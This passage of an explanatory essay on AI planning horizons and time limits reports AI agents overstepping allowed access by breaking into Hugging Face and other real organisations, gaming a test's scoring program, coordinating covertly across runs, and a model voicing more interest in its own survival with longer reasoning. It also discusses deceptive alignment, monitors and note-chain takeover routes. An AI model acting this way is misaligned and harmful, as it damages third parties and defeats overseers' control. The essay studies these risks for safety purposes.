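Even then, MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming test, for example, the agent could look at the expected answers and write a program that just printed them. An agent still gains by misleading the overseer about its current action. The method only stops training from rewarding multi-step tricks, so an agent might use one for some other reason.

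The team could not prove that a shorter horizon makes an agent safer. In its example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91 points in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead is lured onto another path and ends with −91. A short-sighted agent could stumble into a long exploit through the same kind of luck.

The length of a step is a more serious problem for a superintelligent AI. The team advises making each step too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm, with a margin of safety. One reply might be short enough for a chatbot, but it would be too long for an AI that could persuade an official with a single message to open every sluice, and it is hard to see how to divide a reply further.

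Google DeepMind's survey concludes that training an AI with a short horizon greatly reduces the opportunities for cheating, although a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval. It also describes MONA as the main exception among methods otherwise untested on leading AI systems. But MONA's language-model tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is far behind current models, and each task had only two steps. The tests are good evidence that the mechanism works, but very weak evidence about an AI that plans dams.

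### Selecting for long-term behaviour

A developer can bring back long-term behaviour without changing how any agent learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a variant of the daily take-or-give dilemma from *Scheming AIs*. In the variant, an agent plays against its own past and either cooperates (gives) or defects (takes) in each round.

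| Previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns an agent half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduces its reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −½ per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. With a discount factor of zero and a standard learning algorithm, the agents nearly always defected, as intended.

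The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of agents from the highest-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. An agent that usually cooperates probably cooperated in the previous round, so it starts the next one in a better position. It therefore tends to outscore a habitual defector when the training process compares them, even if no agent looks ahead.

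A government could do the same thing by accident. Suppose it trains twenty sluice controllers to plan only one day ahead, and every December it replaces the worst with copies of those that have stored the most water. After several years, the controllers might behave as if they were planning for December. This would be welcome if it meant they wasted less groundwater, but the same selection would also favour a controller that gradually took over a neighbouring region's pumps.

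Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each agent to a different copy of the game after every round. Another agent then received the benefit of its cooperation, so cooperating no longer improved its own score. This usually brought cooperation close to its original level. But with only ten agents and a comparison after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It also failed in a simulated news service, where a program tried to predict which articles people would click. The program could improve its predictions by learning about its readers or by making them more predictable. Population-based training made readers' interests change faster and further, and moving the programs between groups of readers didn't solve the problem.

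These results don't show that the agents had acquired long-term goals. In the game against its past self, each agent consisted of a single adjustable number that set how often it defected, so it could not plan. Carlsmith's question about the gold coins concerns a much more capable system, which might learn from ten-minute episodes to want coins for all time.

The MONA tests also don't show whether agents would sacrifice anything in one episode for a later one, because they measured how agents performed within an episode. The MONA paper notes that training a system on one step at a time doesn't limit it to thinking one step at a time. Language models learn by predicting the next small piece of text, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A more direct test would train a capable model on short episodes, then let it give up some reward in one episode to gain more in the next.

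### Budgets for thinking

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers measure this reasoning in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one, and can cap the number a model may use. Such a cap is closer to a compute limit than to a run-time limit.

Models don't always keep to their budgets. *s1* (2025) therefore scores methods of controlling a model's reasoning by how often the model stays within the set bounds and how accurate its answers are. It also finds that the benefit of further thinking eventually levels off, or the model runs out of room for more text.

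A token budget for each answer doesn't limit total computation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also lists more attempts, deeper searches, more rounds of checking and the use of outside tools as ways to increase it. A developer could keep every answer within a strict limit and still use more computation by generating a thousand short answers and keeping the best.

The developer could also do more of the work in advance. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats computation for training and for repeated attempts as one budget, to find the best way to divide it.

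### When more thinking makes things worse

The experiments don't show that an AI simply becomes safer as it thinks less, even if thinking gives it time to find dangerous plans. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one question, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer to every question of this type was two.

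Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% with long reasoning. Its accuracy fell to around 80% when irrelevant computer code replaced the mathematics. When the question contained five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with the computer code it did better when the researchers gave it a larger reasoning budget. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests.

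The results also depended on how the researchers varied the length of reasoning. In some experiments they asked for a particular amount, and in others they asked the same question five times without specifying an amount and ranked the answers by length. On logic puzzles, o3-mini improved when they asked it to think more, but when they didn't specify an amount, its longest answers were less accurate than its shortest. Perhaps it wrote more on attempts that were already going wrong, in which case a shorter budget might not have helped.

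The finding most relevant to the purpose of a time limit is that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer (Gema et al.). The test measured what the model wrote, not whether it would resist a shutdown, and other models showed different patterns. Still, the result suggests that developers should test a model at several reasoning budgets, because its answers about being stopped may change between a minute of reasoning and an hour.

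### When more thinking helps

More thinking can also make a model harder to manipulate. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer while people tried to trick them into misbehaving. In many cases, the share of attacks that worked fell towards zero without special training against them, but there were important exceptions.

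This is a reason to let the river AI think more. A landowner might hide an instruction in one of the thousands of documents the AI reads, telling it to favour his valley. An AI that has to answer quickly may be more likely to obey it.

This benefit depends on who can see the reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar improvement in smaller models that anyone can download. But when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less secure. One likely cause is that a longer text has more places for a mistake. If each page of reasoning had an independent 1% chance of revealing something dangerous, the chance of at least one such page would be about 10% in ten pages and about 63% in a hundred.

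The benefit also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model already resists attacks fairly well and when the attacks resemble material from its training. A model with poor defences gains much less.

This pattern may matter more for a superintelligent AI than any of the individual scores. Such a system presumably wouldn't miscount two pieces of fruit, but longer thought might still make a well-trained system more careful and give a badly trained system more time to find a way around its instructions. The same time limit could make one AI safer and another more dangerous, so parliament would need to know which kind of AI it had before choosing the limit.

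Cutting an AI's reasoning short also leaves people with less to inspect. Google DeepMind's survey describes experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read agents' written reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only their actions. The survey warns that written reasoning doesn't always match what a model is computing, so reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence that a plan is safe. Still, an official with fifty pages of reasoning about the dams is more likely to notice a problem than one with only the finished plan. If the budget counts only written tokens, developers also have a reason to build systems that do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

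## Real incidents and what remained after the programs stopped

The agents in the MONA tests cheated on toy problems, where they couldn't hurt anyone outside the experiment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Those agents have since stopped, so investigators have been able to study what they left behind, how long people took to notice the break-in and how much of the damage they could repair.

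### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test with some safeguards off, to measure the models' full ability, and that it tried to cut the agents off from the internet. The agents were also supposed to work separately. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so they could fool it.

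OpenAI gave each agent a budget of reasoning tokens, and some budgets were large enough to last many days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level control in several groups of machines.

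The incident provides some support for tighter limits. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its surroundings and end up on the message board. Difficulty mattered too, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 (of the test's 898) that no model had ever solved. An agent with a tighter limit might have given up on one of these tasks before it found the board.

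### Work that passed from one run to the next

The budget limit on each agent did not restrict what the group could do. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 had started the main message board and used up much of its budget by 9 July. A newer agent then arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the newer agent went on to coordinate the work of hundreds of others.

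Agents that were about to run out of budget also became useful to the others. METR describes "recruiters" that looked for such agents and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own attempts at the test. Jarne Ornia and colleagues predict similar risk-taking by agents near the end of a run, which have little left to lose, but these agents took the risk to benefit the group. Some agents also set up automatic signals to send information back to the board after they had stopped.

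At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them before their budgets ran out. OpenAI can't have done it in response to the attack, because it didn't connect its agents with Hugging Face until eight days later.

This was an accidental trial of a sudden shutdown, and the shutdown seems to have helped. Activity fell sharply, although METR thinks this was partly because the agents hadn't found anything useful about the scoring program. But the remaining agents still had the stolen credentials, collected more that afternoon, and copied private source code early the next day. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out.

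### Effects that survived a clean-up

OpenAI had already cleared out the agents' messages once. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and by early July their activity was heavy enough to knock out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, replaced it on 6 July with a fresh copy that had none of the old messages, and let the tests resume the next day. Agents built a new message board within two days.

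The reason may be that OpenAI had trained some of these models while the earlier board existed. In reviews of past training, the company found cases where agents had earned reward for exploiting their surroundings or communicating through improvised channels. If that is the reason, the earlier runs had changed the models themselves, and deleting the messages couldn't reverse that.

On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems, and used them to regain administrator access. The new agents had not taken part in the first attack. Switching off every original agent on 13 July would not have prevented this unless someone had also found and removed the keys and code.

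### How long people took to notice

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, about two days after they first read data from one of its production machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but the company didn't yet know which model powered the agents.

OpenAI took longer to learn that the agents were its own. On 20 July, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating something else. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. This was nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

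Nine days is not long for a security investigation, but OpenAI had seen earlier signs, and most of the delay came from people failing to see how serious they were. A team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service, but the leaders of the incident response did not realize that the agents were coordinating.

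People may need hours to act even after they know something is wrong. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of one of OpenAI's machines. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and expects them to pause that activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. At that pace, the river AI could run for its full hour before anyone stopped it.

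Finding out exactly what had happened took longer still. OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months.

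### What they could repair

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to cybersecurity tests. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Replacing credentials can prevent further access, but it can't make copied data secret again.

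OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, they found one more version still in use and shut that down too, so the company needed several days to be sure it had turned everything off, even on its own machines.

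### A package online for an hour

The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the partner that provided the test environment. The models mostly believed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise.

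In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the roughly one hour before the registry's automatic security removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages. Claude hadn't known the company existed, but it obtained the company's credentials and used them to reach more of the company's systems. Removing the package prevented new installations but did not revoke those credentials.

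This case is the closest of these to a one-hour limit, because the package was online for about an hour, roughly as long as the river AI would run. But Anthropic doesn't say how long the run that produced the package lasted, or give the time or compute limits for any of the six runs.

In one of the other two cases, which covered four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the company was real, but carried on. In the other, a newer internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. But the newer model stopped only after the break-in, and because of its own judgement, which a time limit doesn't rely on.

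The earliest of these incidents happened in April, 12 to 16 weeks before Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July. By 30 July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It was helping them repair the damage and still trying to reach the third. Once Anthropic started looking, it found the incidents in two days. They had gone unnoticed mainly because nobody had searched the records for them.

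There was a similar gap in Australia, where an AI agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026 and the government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Whoever reported the access may have known about it for some time, so discovery could have taken less than 84 days.

### How often it happens

The six runs at Anthropic were about one in every 23,500 it reviewed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found a much higher rate in its cybersecurity tests, with 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. The two rates measure different things, because Anthropic was looking for break-ins at real organisations, while an unsanctioned action can be much less serious.

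But a government that relied on short runs would need many of them. As an illustration, if each run independently had the institute's rate of about 8%, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action would be 57% with ten January copies and more than 99.9% with a hundred. That action might be trivial, but the time limit on each copy would not make it so.

### Two older programs

Software with no intelligence has done fast damage before. Schneier asks how the Hugging Face attack differs from the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet. A later worm, Slammer, began spreading on 25 January 2003. According to David Moore and colleagues, who traced the outbreak, it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in all. It disrupted cash machines and airline flights.

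People noticed Slammer almost immediately because it flooded networks with traffic. They could also repair most of the damage. The worm stayed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it, and installing an update that had been available for six months kept it from coming back.

On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a faulty update was the cause. The software made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. Staff knew within minutes that something was wrong but couldn't find the cause, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse. Before trading opened, the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

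The 45-minute run did great harm even though people noticed the problem while it was happening. Knight's loss was permanent, but others could still trade the next day, and the failure didn't give anyone lasting power over the market.

| Incident | Duration | Time or compute limit | What remained | Discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 4½ days | token budgets, some lasting many days | stolen credentials, copied code, keys that later agents used | about 2 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI | rebuilt systems, but the agents had already copied data |
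| Anthropic's package | online for about 1 hour | undisclosed | stolen credentials | during the July review | registry removed the package; the company's repairs are undisclosed |
| Anthropic's other two cases | undisclosed | undisclosed | extracted credentials and access to private data | during the July review | still under way on 30 July |
| Slammer | most of its spread in 10 minutes | none | infected machines | almost immediate | restart and update |
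| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | none | a loss of over $460 million | within minutes | software stopped, money gone |

### Cases that people never find

People quickly notice failures with obvious effects, such as Slammer and Knight, but less visible ones can go undetected for months. The known delays are a biased sample because the table omits incidents that nobody has found. A review in July can find an incident from April, but it can't show that another would stay hidden for five years. The typical delay may therefore be longer than these examples suggest.

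The sample also exaggerates the danger in some ways. The AI incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in tests that asked models to attack computers, with some of the usual safeguards off. OpenAI reports that in its own preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. A river AI that parliament has asked for a water plan would also presumably have less reason to attack anyone than an agent given an impossible hacking task.

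Nothing in these cases has lasted nearly as long as a dam, but the agents weren't trying to make their effects last. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the automatic scoring program but little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. People took weeks to understand agents that made little effort to hide from them, so an AI that wanted to protect a lasting change could be much harder to catch and reverse.

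Some of the missing information is directly relevant to time limits. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and at least 7% of the records it examined contained actions that the agents had falsified as tests. OpenAI withheld the exact sizes of the agents' budgets to protect its intellectual property. Without the budget sizes, outsiders can't tell how small a budget would have kept most agents off the message board, or whether the agents could still have done useful work with it.

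## Whether short-horizon AI is enough for long-term decisions

A parliament that lets its AI look only a year ahead still has to decide things like what a river should be like in fifty years. If people can make such decisions well with the help of short-horizon AI, they lose little by keeping the limit and have no strong reason to lift it. Otherwise, a country or company that lifts the limit will outdo its rivals, who will probably then lift theirs too.

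Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that people can make long-term decisions with the help of short-horizon AI. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Stories about losing control of AI typically set it against people who have no AI help, which Barak and Edelman consider the wrong comparison.

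They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a program or a bridge design. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has been tried. This differs slightly from a planning horizon. A bridge has to stand for decades, but designing one counts as short-term work because engineers can test the design's stability before building it. For the river, the strength of a dam is a short-term problem, and keeping the peace between the regions is a long-term one.

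Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they think people would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were the only powerful AIs in several key fields, and they doubt that this will happen.

### How far ahead intelligence helps

Barak and Edelman mainly argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead someone tries to predict. Errors grow with time until a forecast is no better than a rule of thumb, such as the average rainfall for the month. Past that point, a brilliant forecaster has no advantage over an ordinary one. They cite weather records, where better technology has greatly improved forecasts but accuracy still falls steeply at longer ranges. Heavy computation helps most in a middle range of days to weeks.

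Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow roughly exponentially. If they doubled every two days, for example, measuring ten times more accurately would extend a useful weather forecast by less than a week.

People planning a dam need to know the likely range of wet and dry years in the valley. They don't need to know whether it will rain there on a given day in 2060, which no AI can know today. The range is much easier to estimate.

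When the essay appeared on LessWrong, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected more generally that a chaotic system's starting point eventually stops mattering if the system stays within fixed bounds, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries and are nowhere near their bounds, so an early advantage can last. If one side's resources grow by 3% a year and the other's by 2%, after a century the first side's will have grown about 19-fold and the second's about 7-fold, without either side having to predict what would happen in any particular year.

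Barak answered that such a trend is the predictable part of the future and that a fairly simple rule captures it, while the rest is noise that even clever planners can't predict. Kosoy replied that slow and fast processes affect each other, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what to do this week.

Barak's answer works better for forecasting than for action. Someone who knows that growth compounds still has to find the extra 1% of growth. Finding it may take only short-term skill, in which case the human chief executive's AI engineers can look for it too. Edelman, who posts on LessWrong as benedelman, asked one critic why an AI without superhuman foresight would be more likely to take over the world than ambitious people helped by short-term AI. He thought the methods that restrain dangerous people, such as coordination and mutual deterrence, could also restrain an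 AI that wasn't significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries.

This assumes that short-term tools serve people as well as an AI's own abilities serve the AI. Kosoy doubted it, because people have to specify what they want from a tool. In a cyberwar, for example, they would have to define "hacking" precisely enough for an AI to prevent it. Barak thought hacking was fairly well defined, since people already catalogue weaknesses in software and can check whether an attack works. Kosoy conceded that hacking was an especially bad example for her case, but said that a proof about software can miss a flaw in the hardware, and that nobody knows how to verify defences against a biological attack. Keeping the peace over a river is probably more like the biological case than the software one.

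### What leaders score on tests

Barak and Edelman also argue that if intelligence were the key to long-term decisions, the people who make those decisions should be exceptionally intelligent. Their data are average scores from Swedish army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues compiled for men in various occupations.

| Occupation | Score above average, in standard deviations | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
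|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher on tests than the heads of even the largest firms but earned a third as much. A leader chosen mainly for test scores would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average. Barak and Edelman consider it unlikely that companies are all making the same mistake in choosing chief executives, given how much they pay them.

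But chief executives' scores rise with firm size, which suggests that intelligence does help with bigger decisions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, called this the weakest part of the essay. He argued that chief executives also need experience and abilities that such tests measure poorly, and that companies don't choose them perfectly. The data also cover only the human range, so they can't show how well a superintelligence far outside that range would plan.

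### Long-term goals from short-term training

Even if long-term AI had no great advantage, people might build it by accident. Barak and Edelman think this is avoidable, because training pushes a system towards the objective it rewards. They give the example of GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word of a text. If it wrote "blah" over and over, the first few would be hard to predict, but after about ten it could predict the next one almost perfectly. A model optimizing its total score over a long text might therefore write "blah" forever, because the later good predictions would outweigh the first few bad ones. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately and used text written by people.

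They also argued that training on distant rewards would be hard. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. An agent rewarded only after 1,000 steps would almost never receive a reward to learn from. In 2022, they could reasonably write that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings.

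That has changed. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 to reason through long problems, and METR's tests now include software tasks that take people a working day or more. This may have become possible because models now start with more skill. By the same calculation, a model that starts with enough skill to cut the risk at each step from 1% to 0.1% completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time. The "blah" example is also less reassuring about such training, which can reward a whole chain of actions for its final result. But this won't necessarily make the model care about anything beyond the end of the task.

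Kosoy thought that training an AI on short tasks might give it an unrelated long-term goal that happens to make it perform well on them. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, but people want many things that have little to do with descendants.

Christiano described one way this could happen, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. Suppose that partway through training an AI has some long-term goal, such as controlling the river's water in 2100. If it performs badly, training will change it and it may lose that goal. An AI that understands this will perform as well as it can. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI this reason to perform well, but only a few short-term goals do, so training could easily produce an AI with a long-term goal. He guessed there was a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and that simple remedies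 couldn't fix it.

Edelman found the story speculative but plausible. He had doubts partly because an AI with a distant goal has to work out, in each episode, that performing well would serve that goal. An AI with the right short-term goal can get better at the task over many episodes without this reasoning, so training may favour the short-term goal. He also noted that the argument for losing control needs deceptive alignment to happen almost every time, because otherwise people could still build powerful short-term AI. Christiano agreed that occasional failures would be much better, but people might have trouble telling which of their systems were deceptive.

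He also described a simpler way for the horizon to grow. Suppose a river AI fakes its January gauge readings to get a good score, and officials find out in April and penalise it. The AI might learn not to fake readings, or it might learn only to avoid fakes that officials would discover by April. In the second case, the penalty has taught it to think three months ahead. If officials keep correcting the AI for whatever they find later, they may select for one that looks further and further ahead.

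Edelman doubted that companies would tolerate an AI that tampers with its own results, since the tampering would hurt them. Christiano thought many would settle for the quick fix because it would make the visible problem disappear. Two later cases give Christiano some support, though neither shows an AI hiding a long-term goal. In the MONA experiments, agents started cheating again when the overseer's approval depended on results. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environments.

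### Forecasting tournaments

If Barak and Edelman are right about the limits of prediction, AI should overtake people at short-range forecasting and gain less at long-range forecasting. Professional forecasters still beat the bots in head-to-head tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that their lead grew from 11 points in the first quarter of that period to 20 in the last. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, projected that AI could pass its professionals by mid-2027.

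On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered events only about four months ahead.

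ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report on an AI system of the same name, claimed parity in late 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions with known answers are the shortest-range ones.

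Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price, after correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and one AI system came close. Both may be near the limit of what anyone can know, as Barak and Edelman would expect, or it may be only that the price already contained most of the available information.

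Skill can extend that limit. In a 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times article, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a fivefold gain, but 300 days is still much less than the life of a dam. Nobody knows how much further ahead a superintelligence could predict.

Parliament also needs to forecast what each possible decision would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts thought they were probably still behind the best people. The institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay the same game with one decision changed, which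 they can't do with a real river. Long-range forecasts are harder still to test, since researchers would have to wait decades for the answers.

Even so, these results support the idea of a human government with AI advisers. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. A short run can also produce a long-range forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, fourteen years away.

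### A year of running a shop

An AI that forecasts well may still be bad at managing something for a long time. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, tests long-term management by having an AI run a simulated vending machine. In its best run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered stock sensibly and noticed that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, it couldn't stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist, and announced that the business had closed. It then sent an "emergency" email when the simulation kept charging fees.

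Later models do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the benchmark that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a contest in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

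This is evidence against the idea that AI can't stay coherent over a long project, but not yet against Barak and Edelman's claim. An agent can end with a good balance by restocking and setting prices sensibly each day, without any strategy for the year. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that the final result alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded. A direct test of Barak and Edelman's claim would compare an AI manager with a human manager who had short-term AI to help, over the same simulated year.

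AI agents have done worse in real shops. Futurism describes a trial in a newspaper's offices in which one AI agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The trial used older models, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

### Bounded services

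Some people would rather not have a chief executive of this kind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that superintelligence could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent with its own long-term goals. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time, then stop. Some of them would develop new services. For the river, one service might estimate rainfall, another design a dam, and a third look for flaws in the design.

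People would still have to combine the pieces into a policy. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI advisers that can explain how each decision would improve something people can measure. They contrast such an adviser with an AI chief executive whose strategy pays off only if people follow it for years, and whose only justification is a vast tree of moves and countermoves. A parliament could check the adviser's reasons one decision at a time, but it would have to follow the chief executive's strategy without being able to check it.

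In an exchange with Edelman that appears in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Sam Marks pointed out that writing a plan for long-term profit is itself a short-term task. Developers could train an AI to do it with short-term feedback, for example by comparing its plans with human predictions. The AI's only goal would be to write a good plan, but someone who followed the plan would be pursuing a long-term goal.

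This can bring back the danger a short horizon was meant to remove. Suppose parliament asks for the plan most likely to keep the peace on the river for a century. A very good planner may notice that future parliaments are the main threat to any settlement, and recommend a law that makes the quotas almost impossible to amend. The request alone makes a lock-in look like the best answer, even if the planner doesn't want power or care what happens after it stops.

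### Many short runs, one long government

A chain of short runs can also pursue a long-term plan without a human planner. Each run reads the notes that earlier runs left, looks at the current situation, acts, and writes notes for the next run:

(action, new notes) = f(old notes, new observations)

where f is the AI. No run has to last long, but the notes can record a goal, progress towards it and what to do next. If the notes tell each January copy to bring one more pumping station under central control, the chain can take over the whole river in thirty years, although each copy runs for a minute.

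The vending simulations already work partly this way. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, puts the limit on what an agent can keep in view at 69,000 tokens. An agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year, enough to fill that space roughly 900 to 1,400 times. It drops older text as it goes and keeps track of the business with notes and reminders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went further and passed notes between separate runs.

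Barak and Edelman's own essay describes grids of very simple cells, each of which remembers almost nothing and reacts only to its neighbours. With enough cells, such a grid can imitate any computer. In such a system, they write, total resources matter more than the complexity of any one part. The same reasoning applies to an AI that runs for a minute at a time and leaves notes for the next run. If the notes are good enough, the time limit makes the chain of runs slower and clumsier but doesn't restrict what it can eventually do.

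In a chain of short AI runs, any run may misread its notes or leave out something important. If each yearly copy had an independent 1% chance of losing the original aim, only about 37% of chains would still have it after a century. But the exact records and resets that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes could prevent much of this drift.

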